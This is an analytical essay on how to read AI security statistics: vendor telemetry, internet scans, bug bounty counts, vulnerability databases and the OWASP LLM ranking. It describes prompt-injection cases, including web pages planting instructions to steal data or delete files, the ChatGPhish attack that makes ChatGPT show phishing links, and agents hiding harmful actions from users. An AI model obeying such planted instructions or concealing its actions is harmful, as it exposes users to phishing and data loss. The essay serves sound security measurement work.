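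A stronger example is the heading "Encryption is effectively absent across all clouds". It is based on data showing that 87% to 98% of organisations, depending on the AI service they used, had not set up encryption keys that they manage themselves. The cloud provider still encrypted their data by default. Some regulated companies need to control their own keys, but the default is a reasonable choice for many others.

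### How customers differ from other firms

Orca's customers could be either more or less vulnerable than other firms. Some may have bought its product after a breach, or because they run hundreds of cloud services, which would make customers more vulnerable than average. But customers also have a security budget, security staff and a product that detects their mistakes, which should make them less vulnerable. A small business with one chatbot and no security staff probably doesn't appear in any vendor's telemetry.

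Changes in a vendor's mix of customers can also create a trend. Suppose 40% of a vendor's small customers and 90% of its large ones have some weakness, and 30% of its customers are large. The overall rate is 55%. Two years later the rates have fallen to 35% and 85%, but the vendor has been selling mainly to big companies, and 80% of its customers are now large. The overall rate is now 75%, so the vendor could truthfully announce a rise of 20 percentage points even though the weakness had become less common in both groups.

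Readers can't tell how much of this happened between Orca's 2024 and 2026 reports. On its methodology page, Orca says it weighted the percentages, but doesn't explain how or break down its customers by size, industry or country. With those details, other researchers could reweight the results to resemble a wider population. Following the same customers from one report to the next would give a better measure of the trend.

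Telemetry also misses whatever the product can't detect. The ten most popular models in Orca's data are all OpenAI models running on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Orca says Anthropic's Claude doesn't show up in the same way because customers increasingly reach it by other routes. The list therefore ranks models on Azure, and the security findings probably have similar gaps.

Companies that filter employees' messages to chatbots can report the share of prompts that contain, for example, confidential data. Such figures need even more care, because heavy users dominate them. If the share at one firm is 2%, a single employee who pastes in customer records all day could be responsible for most of those prompts, or hundreds of people could each have made one mistake. In either case, the 2% describes how people use AI and doesn't show how many AI systems have a weakness.

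### Scans for exposed servers

An internet-wide scan comes closest to a complete list. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a scanner can contact nearly all the public ones. It sends each a short request and records which ones reply as a particular program would. Researchers can scan this way for model servers, which run AI models, and tool servers, which let AI agents use files, databases and other software.

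The results of such scans are easy to exaggerate, because three different conditions can all sound like vulnerability:

- An exposed server is one that anybody on the internet can contact.
- A misconfigured server has an unsafe setting, such as no password on a service meant for staff.
- An exploitable server is one that an attacker can actually make break a security requirement, for example by running commands on it or reading private files.

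Suppose a scan finds 10,000 exposed model servers. Of these, 6,000 accept requests without a password and 500 run a version with a known flaw that lets outsiders take control. Any of the three numbers could reasonably appear in a headline, provided the headline correctly described what was counted. Some of the 6,000 may be public demonstrations that are open on purpose. Others may let strangers run up the owner's computing bill, which makes them exploitable even if the software has no bug.

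The figure of 500 is likely to be the least certain. Scanners can usually read a version number, but in many places it would be illegal to test whether the attack works. Owners sometimes repair a flaw without changing the version number, and some apparent servers are decoys that security researchers set up to watch attackers.

A scan can give a good count of exposed servers but a poor estimate of the share of all servers that are exposed, because it can't see servers on private networks. In this example, 60% of exposed servers have no password. If there were another 90,000 servers on private networks, all with passwords or out of reach, only 6% of all model servers would be open to strangers.

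The risk from a flaw can depend heavily on whether the system is exposed to the internet. Orca's report lists Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many computers, among the AI packages with known flaws that its customers use most often. Most of those customers may keep Ray on private networks. In 2024, a campaign known as ShadowRay compromised hundreds of groups of computers running Ray that their owners had left open to the internet. For an owner deciding what to fix first, a scan that finds an open Ray server is much more useful than a count of companies that have Ray installed.

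### Hidden instructions on web pages

Researchers can also scan for attacks. In 2026 Google published the results of searching Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, for indirect prompt injection. Each monthly snapshot has 2 billion to 3 billion pages, mostly from the English-speaking web. The archive leaves out sites that require a login or disallow crawling, including most social media.

Google's researchers first searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection tend to quote examples of it. The researchers then used Gemini to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

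Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, requests for AI agents to stay away, or attempts to make an assistant recommend a business. A smaller group was malicious, including some meant to steal data and others meant to make an assistant delete the user's files. Google saw little sophistication in these and thought many were experiments. Its method partly explains the lack of sophistication, because a skilled attacker would probably avoid the best-known phrases, and the researchers acknowledge that they might miss unusual ones.

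The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so readers can't tell whether the increase was chance. It easily could be if the number of pages rose from 25 to 33, but not if it rose from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also does not say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If one snapshot had 2 billion pages and the next had 3 billion, the number of malicious pages could grow by 50% while their share of the web stayed the same.

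Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says that the open web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Google's data support the idea that people are experimenting with such traps, but without a count, the data can't show how common the traps are.

Even with a count, the study would measure how many attacks are in circulation, not how many systems are vulnerable. A malicious page does no harm if no agent reads it, or if every agent that reads it ignores the instructions. But a count would help estimate how often agents encounter attacks. If one page in a million were malicious, an agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one about every three years. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and attackers put their instructions where agents are likely to look, so the rate for some agents could be much higher.

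## Counts from bug bounty programmes

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for valid reports, produce better evidence than surveys because one person has demonstrated each flaw and another has checked it. But the number of valid reports also depends on where researchers look and what the system's owner accepts.

Suppose a retailer's AI systems have 50 flaws. Its bounty programme covers only the customer chatbot, which has 20 of them. Researchers find 12 but report only 10, because the other two would earn too little to be worth writing up. Several researchers report the same flaws, so the retailer receives 25 reports about those 10. It also receives 15 reports that describe no real problem. Its staff then triage the reports, deciding which are genuine and how serious they are. They fail to reproduce one flaw and file two others as ordinary bugs. After removing duplicates, they have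 seven valid reports.

If the retailer adds its shopping agent to the programme next year, the count could double without a programmer making a single new mistake.

### Scope and pay

A programme's scope is the list of systems and types of flaw that it invites researchers to report on. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) covers bounty and disclosure programmes that the company ran for its customers between July 2024 and June 2025. Programmes with fewer than five systems in scope consistently received fewer valid reports. Those that had updated their scope in the past six months received more than four times as many submissions as those that had not updated it for over 18 months. This may be partly because companies with many new products update their scope more often, and new products tend to have more flaws.

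Scope also determines which kinds of flaw can appear in the count. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, so they didn't count towards the total. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got past the biology safeguards of its ChatGPT agent. A rise in jailbreak reports after such a change would reflect OpenAI's decision to pay for them, whether or not its models had become easier to jailbreak.

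HackerOne's AI figures include both security and safety reports. The company attributes 65% of the growth in valid AI reports to security issues such as prompt injection, and 35% to safety issues such as unethical misuse or unreliable output. A programme that accepted only security flaws would have rejected the safety reports.

Pay has a measurable effect too. HackerOne examined 68 reward cuts of at least 20% made by programmes between 2018 and 2025, comparing the 12 weeks before each cut with the 12 weeks after. Valid reports fell by 22% on average, and reports of critical flaws fell by half. The analysis had no comparison group, and some programmes may have cut rewards just after an unusual surge, in which case reports would have fallen anyway. Either way, the number of critical flaws in these systems is unlikely to have halved in 12 weeks.

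The average reward for a valid AI report rose by about 42% in the year to June 2025, as total rewards rose 339% and the number of reports rose 210% (4.39/3.10). Over roughly the same period, the share of surveyed researchers who focused on AI systems rose from 9% to 19%. Some probably came for the money and others because there were more AI products to attack, and both would raise the number of reports.

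Pay also affects which flaws researchers look for. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), the CEO, Kara Sprague, said that 68% of researchers in the company's latest survey reported that they had moved towards more complex bugs with higher bounties because of AI. She also said that programmes have less reason to pay for routine bugs. Simple flaws could therefore become rarer in bounty data while staying just as common in the systems.

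### HackerOne's 2025 figures per programme

HackerOne's best-known AI figures are a 210% rise in valid AI reports and a 540% rise in valid prompt injection reports. Over the same year, the number of programmes that it counted as involving AI rose 270%, to 1,121, which implies about 303 the year before. Dividing by the number of programmes gives a rather different picture:

| Measure | Reported increase | Multiple of previous year | Change per programme |
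|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes involving AI | 270% | 3.70 | |
| Valid AI reports | 210% | 3.10 | down 16% |
| Valid prompt injection reports | 540% | 6.40 | up 73% |
| Rewards for valid AI reports | 339% | 4.39 | up 19% |

The average programme therefore received fewer valid AI reports than a year earlier. Prompt injection reports per programme did increase, but by 73% rather than 540%.

This calculation assumes that all the figures cover the same two years, which seems likely because HackerOne gives one timeframe for its platform data. It also assumes that "up 210%" means the number was 3.1 times as large. Some writers use such phrases loosely to mean 2.1 times. If HackerOne did so throughout, AI reports per programme fell by 22% and prompt injection reports per programme doubled.

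The third assumption, that researchers put equal effort into each programme in both years, is the weakest. The share of researchers who focused on AI roughly doubled while the number of programmes nearly quadrupled. If the total number of researchers stayed the same, each programme had about 43% fewer AI specialists. The 16% fall in reports could then reflect less testing rather than safer systems. Programmes also joined at different times. One that added a chatbot to its scope in June 2025 counts the same as one that was open all year, so it would be better to divide by the number of months that programmes were open.

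The 1,121 figure is also defined inconsistently. In the full report, it covers programmes "with AI in Scope or with a Valid AI Report", but HackerOne (2025) wrote in its press release that 1,121 programmes "included AI in scope". Under the full report's definition, a programme that never mentioned AI is counted once it receives a valid AI report. That report increases both the numerator and the denominator, which makes the number of reports per programme harder to interpret.

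Some of the 540% rise may also come from relabelling. Prompt injection was a fairly new label in 2024, and people may have filed some early examples under other categories. In the same report, valid reports of "improper authorization" fell by 9% while two closely related categories rose by 18% and 29%, which HackerOne attributes to researchers and triage staff classifying flaws more precisely.

People who repeated the figures often treated counts of reports as counts of threats or flaws. Sprague said in the press release that "AI vulnerabilities increased by more than 200%". Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) quotes Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, who took the 210% as confirmation of how fast the threat was evolving.

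In March 2026, HackerOne (2026) cited the 540% increase when it launched a product that tests AI systems for prompt injection. The headline was "AI Vulnerabilities Surge 540%", but that figure covered only prompt injection, and all AI reports rose by 210%. The data were also nearly nine months old. A company that sells such tests has an obvious reason to lead with its largest number.

HackerOne could use the data it already has to publish a figure much closer to prevalence. It could report what share of the programmes with AI in scope all year received at least one valid prompt injection report. That share would be a minimum estimate of prevalence among those programmes, since a programme without a report may still have the flaw.

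### Conflicting figures from 2026

The next annual report makes the trend harder to interpret. Using data up to June 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced that valid AI reports had grown 222% in two years. Sprague told Zorz that the number of programmes with AI in scope had doubled over two years.

Both two-year figures appear to start from the same point as the one-year figures in the 2025 report. Setting that starting year to 100 gives:

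| Year to June | Valid AI reports | Programmes involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 100 |
| 2025 | 310 | 370 |
| 2026 | 322 | 200 |

If all the figures are correct and comparable, valid AI reports grew by only 4% in the latest year, and the number of programmes involving AI fell by 46%. That fall is hard to believe when companies were adding AI to many of their products. HackerOne more likely changed a definition, perhaps by no longer counting programmes that had received an AI report but did not have AI in scope. It may also have revised its older data.

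The direction of the trend depends on which figures are used. In the 2025 figures, AI reports per programme fell by 16% in one year, but in the 2026 figures they rose by 61% in two (3.22/2.00). Without the actual counts and a single definition for all three years, neither result is good evidence that AI systems are becoming more or less secure.

The largest increase in the 2026 announcement is for system prompt leakage, up 557%. The 2025 report sorted AI flaws by an older version of OWASP's list, which had no such category. If researchers began using the label only recently, its count would have grown enormously from almost nothing, and some of those reports would previously have appeared under "sensitive information".

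### Reports written with AI

Researchers also use AI to find flaws and write reports, which can change a count even when the systems stay the same. The best public record of this comes from curl, a widely used data transfer program that is not itself an AI system. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually detailed figures on the reports the project receives.

The curl project started its bug bounty in 2019 and by July 2025 had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). But about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", or worthless machine-written reports, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the bounty would stop on 31 January 2026 to reduce what the post called "terror reporting".

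The curl project moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then moved them back on 1 March, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop had since stopped being a problem, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them showed signs of AI help. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *The pressure*.

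| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% | yes |
| Spring 2026 | about 1 a day | 15% to 16% | no |

These figures imply that curl went from about one confirmed vulnerability every ten weeks to about one a week. The program can hardly have become ten times worse in a year, so most of the increase must come from people searching harder with better tools.

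HackerOne found that lower pay brings fewer reports, but curl received more after cutting its rewards to zero. AI had probably made reports so easy to produce that people would write them without pay. Ending the bounty may have driven away people sending junk for money, but the models were improving at the same time, so it isn't possible to tell how much each change raised the quality.

Other programmes have seen a similar shift. Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, asked researchers whether they had used AI (*The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research*, 2026). The share who said yes rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% by the following spring. Wordfence pays the same either way, so researchers have little reason to lie.

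In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague said that reports across HackerOne had risen 76% in a year while the share that proved valid held steady, which would mean roughly 76% more valid reports. Yet HackerOne's annual totals rose only about 9%, from 84,900 in the year to June 2025 to 92,194 in the next. The 76% presumably covers a shorter or later period, and anyone comparing growth in AI reports with this general growth would need to know which period it was.

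Junk reports can also raise the valid count, because triage staff sometimes accept false ones. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are genuine. Its staff accept 90% of the genuine reports and 2% of the false ones, so 45 + 19 = 64 are counted as valid. If another 1,000 false reports arrive, the staff accept 20 of them and the valid count rises to 84, an increase of about 31% with no new flaws.

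### Who decides what is valid

A "valid" report is usually one that a programme's staff accepted under its rules. Those rules can change, as curl's did twice in the autumn of 2026.

In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced in October that people should report flaws of low or medium severity on GitHub. If someone submits one through HackerOne, curl now closes it as "informative" and asks the person to submit it again. In the week of the announcement, curl was receiving about 10 new reports a day, and over 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity. The number of valid curl reports on HackerOne will therefore probably fall sharply, even if researchers keep finding just as many vulnerabilities.

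The project also began to demand more of a flaw before calling it a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes an early test of this stricter standard. In November, the AI company Anthropic scanned curl's code with its own models and reported 45 security vulnerabilities. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

- They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, or 11%.
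- They classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no security impact.
- They found that three were not bugs at all.
- They rejected one as completely wrong, because the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The same scan found 45 vulnerabilities by Anthropic's count and five by curl's. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem in the code, so the disagreement was mostly over which problems count as vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledges that the stricter standard affected the result, so the same reports would probably have produced more than five confirmed vulnerabilities a year earlier.

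Judgements can be even harder for AI systems, where people may dispute whether a behaviour is a flaw or just how the product works. In May 2026 Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso published an attack called ChatGPhish. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, and when a user asks ChatGPT to summarise the page, the summary can include a fake security alert from OpenAI with a working link to a phishing site. According to The Hacker News (2026), the prompt injection was less remarkable than how ChatGPT follows the page's instructions and presents the result as part of its summary.

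Permiso had reported the attack on 29 April through OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform. According to Permiso's timeline, cited in Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page*, OpenAI first marked the report "Not Reproducible", then marked a revised version "Not Applicable" before changing that to a duplicate, which means that someone had already reported the same thing. When Permiso published the attack a month after its first report, the news site The Register reproduced it the same day, according to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026).

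None of the three verdicts would have added Permiso's report to a count of valid, unique flaws. The first two imply that there was nothing to count, while the third implies that the flaw may already be in the total under someone else's name, if OpenAI accepted the earlier report. The verdict could have changed even if ChatGPT's behaviour didn't. The Register's test shows that the attack worked, but not whether it should count as a vulnerability under OpenAI's rules.

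Some platforms now automate much of their triage. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) reports that HackenProof, a smaller bounty platform, handles 70% of submissions without a human and aims for 85% by the end of the year. If such a platform updates its triage model, the share of reports counted as valid could jump. It would help if platforms had people recheck a random sample of both accepted and rejected reports, and published how often the first verdict was wrong.

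### Estimating how many flaws remain

Platforms usually remove duplicate reports before publishing a count, but duplicates can help estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

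Suppose two teams test the same AI system independently. The first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, of which 12 are flaws that the first team also found. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 40 are 40% of the total, so there are about 100. The general formula is:

estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) / flaws found by both

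Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither found. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes this estimate uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval for the total number of flaws runs from roughly 65 to 130.

The main assumption is that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the system really has 200 flaws, 40 easy and 160 hard, and the teams find them at these rates:

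| | Easy flaws (40) | Hard flaws (160) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 24 (60%) | 16 (10%) | 40 |
| Second team | 18 (45%) | 12 (7.5%) | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The teams would report the same 40, 30 and 12, and the formula would again give 100. But 142 flaws would remain unfound instead of 42, and almost all of them would be hard ones.

Other practices make the estimated total too high by reducing the overlap between the flaws that different testers report. If one team tests text and the other tests images, they will find few of the same flaws even if few remain undiscovered. In a bounty programme, the owner may also fix a flaw before a second person can find it, and researchers may not submit a flaw they suspect somebody has already reported.

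The capture-recapture estimate also depends on which reports count as the same flaw, the choice that produces what Christey and Martin call abstraction bias. If a stricter definition of "same" halved the overlap from 12 to 6, the estimated total would double to 200. The teams should therefore agree on a rule for matching reports before they start.

Studies of ordinary software have found different amounts of overlap between the flaws that different people discover. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that 15% to 20% of them were discovered independently at least twice within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of about 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders found only 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. Selection probably explains part of the difference,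 because a flaw stays in a secret collection only if other people have trouble finding it.

AI tools are likely to make overlap between hunters' findings a worse guide to how many flaws remain. Stenberg noticed in April 2026 that curl had begun to receive very detailed duplicate reports. Sprague (2026) argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that hunters who all use the same models share the same blind spots. HackerOne benefits from that argument because it sells access to human researchers, but the statistical problem is real. If two people run the same model on a chatbot and both find the same 30 flaws, the formula gives an estimated total of 30, even though an attacker with a different model or more patience could still find many more.

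## Counts from vulnerability and incident databases

A flaw that a bounty programme accepts may never leave the company's private records. It enters public statistics if someone publishes it in a vulnerability database, or if it causes harm that someone reports to an incident database. Both kinds of database are useful for looking up particular cases, but neither lists the systems that had no reported flaw or harm, so their counts have no denominator.

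### What enters a vulnerability database

Someone who finds a flaw requests a CVE number from an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to assign them, often the product's maker. The CVE record names the product, describes the flaw and usually lists the affected versions, so that owners know what to update.

GitHub publishes similar advisories for open-source packages. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched a year of them, up to January 2026, for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories and excluded 35 for packages whose purpose was unrelated to language models. They then drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260. Two researchers independently labelled each one with the categories of OWASP's 2025 list, allowing more than one label, and then settled their disagreements.

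| OWASP category | Meaning | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | flaws in outside models, tools or code | 44 |
| Excessive agency | a model has too much autonomy or too many permissions | 20 |
| Prompt injection | input makes a model act against its developer's intent | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | a system reveals private data | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | uncontrolled use exhausts computing power or money | 17 |
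| Improper output handling | other software trusts a model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | an attacker tampers with training or reference data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | flaws in how a system stores text for searching | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | a system reveals its hidden instructions | 0 |
| Misinformation | a model produces convincing false statements | 0 |

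The zero for system prompt leakage shows why such counts should not be read as prevalence. Yang and colleagues got most of the applications they tested to leak their system prompts, but those applications run on hosted platforms, while GitHub's advisories cover packages that programmers download.

Flaws in hosted AI services often get no identifier. When a developer fixes a service such as ChatGPT, users have nothing to install, so the developer can make the change without telling anyone. Some companies assign CVE numbers to such flaws anyway, but the choice is largely theirs.

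Model behaviour is also hard to fit into a record that lists affected and fixed versions. A developer might retrain a model so that an attack works 2% of the time instead of 8%, which is an improvement but not a fix. If a thousand applications use that model, it isn't obvious whether to count one flaw or a thousand.

Some reports also go no further because the developer doesn't accept that there is a flaw. For example, OpenAI initially judged the ChatGPhish attack "Not Applicable", though it later changed that verdict.

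### What enters an incident database

Incident databases record actual events, and one of the best known, the AI Incident Database, relies heavily on news coverage to find them. An event usually has to harm someone, be discovered and interest a journalist before it gets an entry. A case where a lawyer cites rulings that a chatbot invented meets all three conditions. If a prompt injection makes an agent forward a company's invoices to a stranger, the company may never notice. These databases therefore probably overrepresent misinformation and underrepresent prompt injection.

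Some collections use "incident" much more broadly. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, includes real breaches, CVE records, attacks that researchers have demonstrated and red-team findings. It also has one entry for each probe in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. If garak's programmers wrote 20 new probes, the dataset could gain 20 "incidents" that correspond to no real event. When two entries describe the same case, the dataset's software merges them and keeps the higher severity rating, which raises the average severity.

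Each entry has a field that separates real-world events from research and vulnerability disclosures. Anyone counting incidents should filter on it first.

### The case against counting vulnerabilities

Even a database without these gaps would be a poor guide to which products are secure. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, a 2025 opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, points out that most records describe flaws that developers have already fixed. If one company fixes 30 flaws and another fixes 12, the first may have written worse code or searched harder. The counts don't show how many flaws remain in either product, and finding no flaws may only mean that a company looked in the wrong place.

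Counts can also steer research badly. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form or web address, is easy to find, so people have found thousands of cases. Researchers then cite those cases as a reason to invent more ways of finding it, and neglect other types of flaw. Companies also have an incentive not to look for flaws if customers judge them by their counts. Developers of hosted AI services can keep their counts low especially easily, since they can fix a flaw without publishing anything.

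The piece proposes measuring repeated mistakes instead:

type recidivism = reports of a type already seen in the project / all reports

A project with no reports has no score, so its developers can't get a good score by not looking for flaws. An AI assistant with 20 reported flaws, all of them prompt injection, would score 95%. That would suggest that its developers are blocking attacks one at a time without limiting what a successful attack can do.

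But this measure also depends on how hard people search. Suppose a project has ten equally common types of flaw. On average, about 18% of the reports would repeat a type already reported if there were five reports, and about 80% if there were 50, even if the developers were equally careful. The measure works best for comparing projects with similar numbers of reports.

### How OWASP combined a vote with database records

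OWASP first used database records to help rank AI risks in its 2026 Top 10 for LLM applications. Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the security company ReversingLabs that the team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The team then built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and found that 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort.

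The practitioners' vote made up three quarters of each risk's weight and the records one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people. This seems sensible, because an entry in a vulnerability database describes a weakness that may never have harmed anybody, even though OWASP (2026) refers to "thousands of real-world AI security incidents".

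The vote and the records disagreed most about prompt injection and misinformation, according to Infosecurity Magazine and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary of the document:

| Risk | Vote compared with records | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | first in the vote, outside the top ten in the records | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | close agreement | 2 | 2 |
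| Excessive agency | close agreement | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | near the bottom of the vote, near the top of the records | 9 | 7 |

The security company Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, infers from misinformation's high ranking that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. A count of records can't establish that, because it doesn't measure cost. Misinformation may also rank high because of the choice of databases. Shifat and colleagues found no misinformation in their 100 advisories, so most of OWASP's examples probably came from the database of harms.

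The mix of sources could even decide which risk comes out ahead. Suppose that 18% of vulnerability records involve prompt injection and none involve misinformation, as in the GitHub sample. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the shares in the harm database are 1% and 30%. The combined results would then depend on how many records came from each:

| Share of records from vulnerability databases | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
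|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14.6% | 6% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 24% |

Prompt injection's first place also depends on how OWASP combined the two sources. If OWASP had averaged positions, prompt injection would probably not have stayed first. It came first in the vote and at best eleventh in the records, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, while a risk that came second in both would average 2. OWASP therefore presumably combined scores, such as the number of votes, in which a big enough lead in the vote could outweigh a low count in the records. If so, first place mainly reflects how strongly practitioners feel about prompt injection.

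A risk's position on the list doesn't show how common it is. The top risk could affect 5% of systems or 95%, and the tenth could be almost as common as the first. Changes in rank don't measure trends either. If every risk became half as common, the ranking could stay the same. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, but Advait Patel, a security engineer who created a tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that it fell because other risks became more urgent, not because it became safer.

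### Whether strong defence explains the low count

OWASP attributes the rarity of prompt injection in the records to a "defense effect". Its report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, argues, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti goes further and tells readers that low incident counts mean the defences are working.

Defences do make a difference, since some models in Dziemian and colleagues' hacking competition resisted attacks far better than others. But every model failed at least once, and other people at OWASP are less optimistic about defence. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which should make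 successful attacks more common.

These views are compatible if the useful defences are outside the model. For example, an agent might follow a planted instruction to email a customer list but lack permission to send email. The injection would succeed, but nobody would lose any data and no incident database would record it.

A bigger difficulty is that strong defence should lower the number of incidents but raise the number of vulnerability records. A team that works hard on prompt injection will search its own products for it, and every weakness it finds and publishes adds a record. This applies the *Communications of the ACM* argument to AI. Strong defence can explain only part of the low count, because OWASP drew on vulnerability databases as well as a database of harms.

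The explanation would also be hard to disprove from the records alone. A high count would have supported first place for prompt injection, and OWASP treats the low count as consistent with first place too. For misinformation, OWASP took a high count at face value. Both readings may be correct, but then the case for ranking prompt injection first comes from the vote. The voters know these systems well, though people who defend against an attack for a living may overrate it. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) suggests similar caution about Wilson's commentary on the list, since Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam.

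Of the rival explanations, misclassification has the most direct evidence. An attack that starts with prompt injection can also involve other weaknesses. In one advisory that Shifat and colleagues describe, an attacker's prompt changes the input a model sends to a tool, the software fails to check that input, and the tool runs it as a command. A classifier could reasonably file this under prompt injection, improper output handling or excessive agency. Of the 18 injection advisories in the sample, ten were also labelled as improper output handling and ten as excessive agency. Seven had both labels, so 13 had at least one. If a classifier gave each record only one label and chose the outcome over the cause, at most five would still count as prompt injection.

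When advisories could have several labels, prompt injection was the third most common category in that GitHub sample. Better defences probably don't explain why it fell out of the top ten in OWASP's records, since they would likely have lowered its rank on GitHub too. The two collections cover different software, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that labelling and the choice of sources account for much of the difference.

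Incidents are probably also under-reported. In the hacking competition, many successful attacks made the agent hide the harmful action from its user, so a real victim may not know there is anything to report. Companies that do notice an attack often have no duty to publish it. Constantin notes that even the EU's new reporting rules cover flaws in products, not how companies deploy agents.

There may also have been few serious attacks so far. The attacks Google found in its search of archived web pages showed little sophistication, though the search could have missed skilled attackers. Criminals who can get a password with an ordinary phishing email have little reason to learn a less reliable method.

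Many injection flaws are probably missing from the vulnerability databases because they have no identifiers. Few titles in Rehberger's series on AI tools include a CVE number, though some of the flaws may have numbers that the titles leave out.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several things have to happen before a real attack becomes a record of prompt injection:

records = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes made public × share labelled as injection

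Very different situations can therefore produce the same count. In these invented examples, each leads to ten records:

| Main cause of the low count | Attempts | Succeed | Made public | Labelled as injection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| Few attacks | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| Under-reporting | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.02% | 50% | 100,000 |
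| Misclassification | 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 5% | 1,000 |

The number of successful attacks varies a thousandfold, and the appropriate response also differs. If the count is low because defences are strong, cutting the defence budget in response would be a mistake. If it is low because attacks are under-reported, the existing defences are failing without anyone noticing.

Logs of attempts and blocks would help most with the first two rows. If companies logged a million attempts and blocked nearly all of them, the defence effect would look much more convincing than if they logged a thousand. But a filter can log only the attacks it recognises. To estimate how many it misses, a company could plant harmless test attacks in the emails and web pages that its agents read, then record how many the filter stops, how many its agents obey and how many staff notice. Investigators could also check a random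 sample of ordinary agent sessions for successful attacks that nobody reported.

Comparing companies would be another way to test whether defence explains the low count. If it does, a larger share of attacks should succeed against companies with weak defences than against those with strong ones. The comparison would have to use logs or independent investigations, because companies with weak defences may also be worse at noticing attacks.

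Misclassification is the easiest explanation to test because the records already exist. OWASP could have people relabel a random sample of its 6,639 records, labeling cause and outcome separately. They should also check some of the 1,075 records that lacked enough detail to sort, since a data leak reported without saying how the attacker got in may well have involved prompt injection.

Researchers could test whether missing identifiers skew the counts by collecting publicly disclosed flaws in a set of AI products and checking which ones have CVE numbers. If ordinary software flaws in those products usually have numbers and prompt injection flaws usually don't, the databases are undercounting prompt injection, regardless of how well products defend against it.

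## Attack success rates from red-team exercises

Red teams know about every attack they make, including the many that would never reach an incident database. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which seems clearly defined as the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of attacks.

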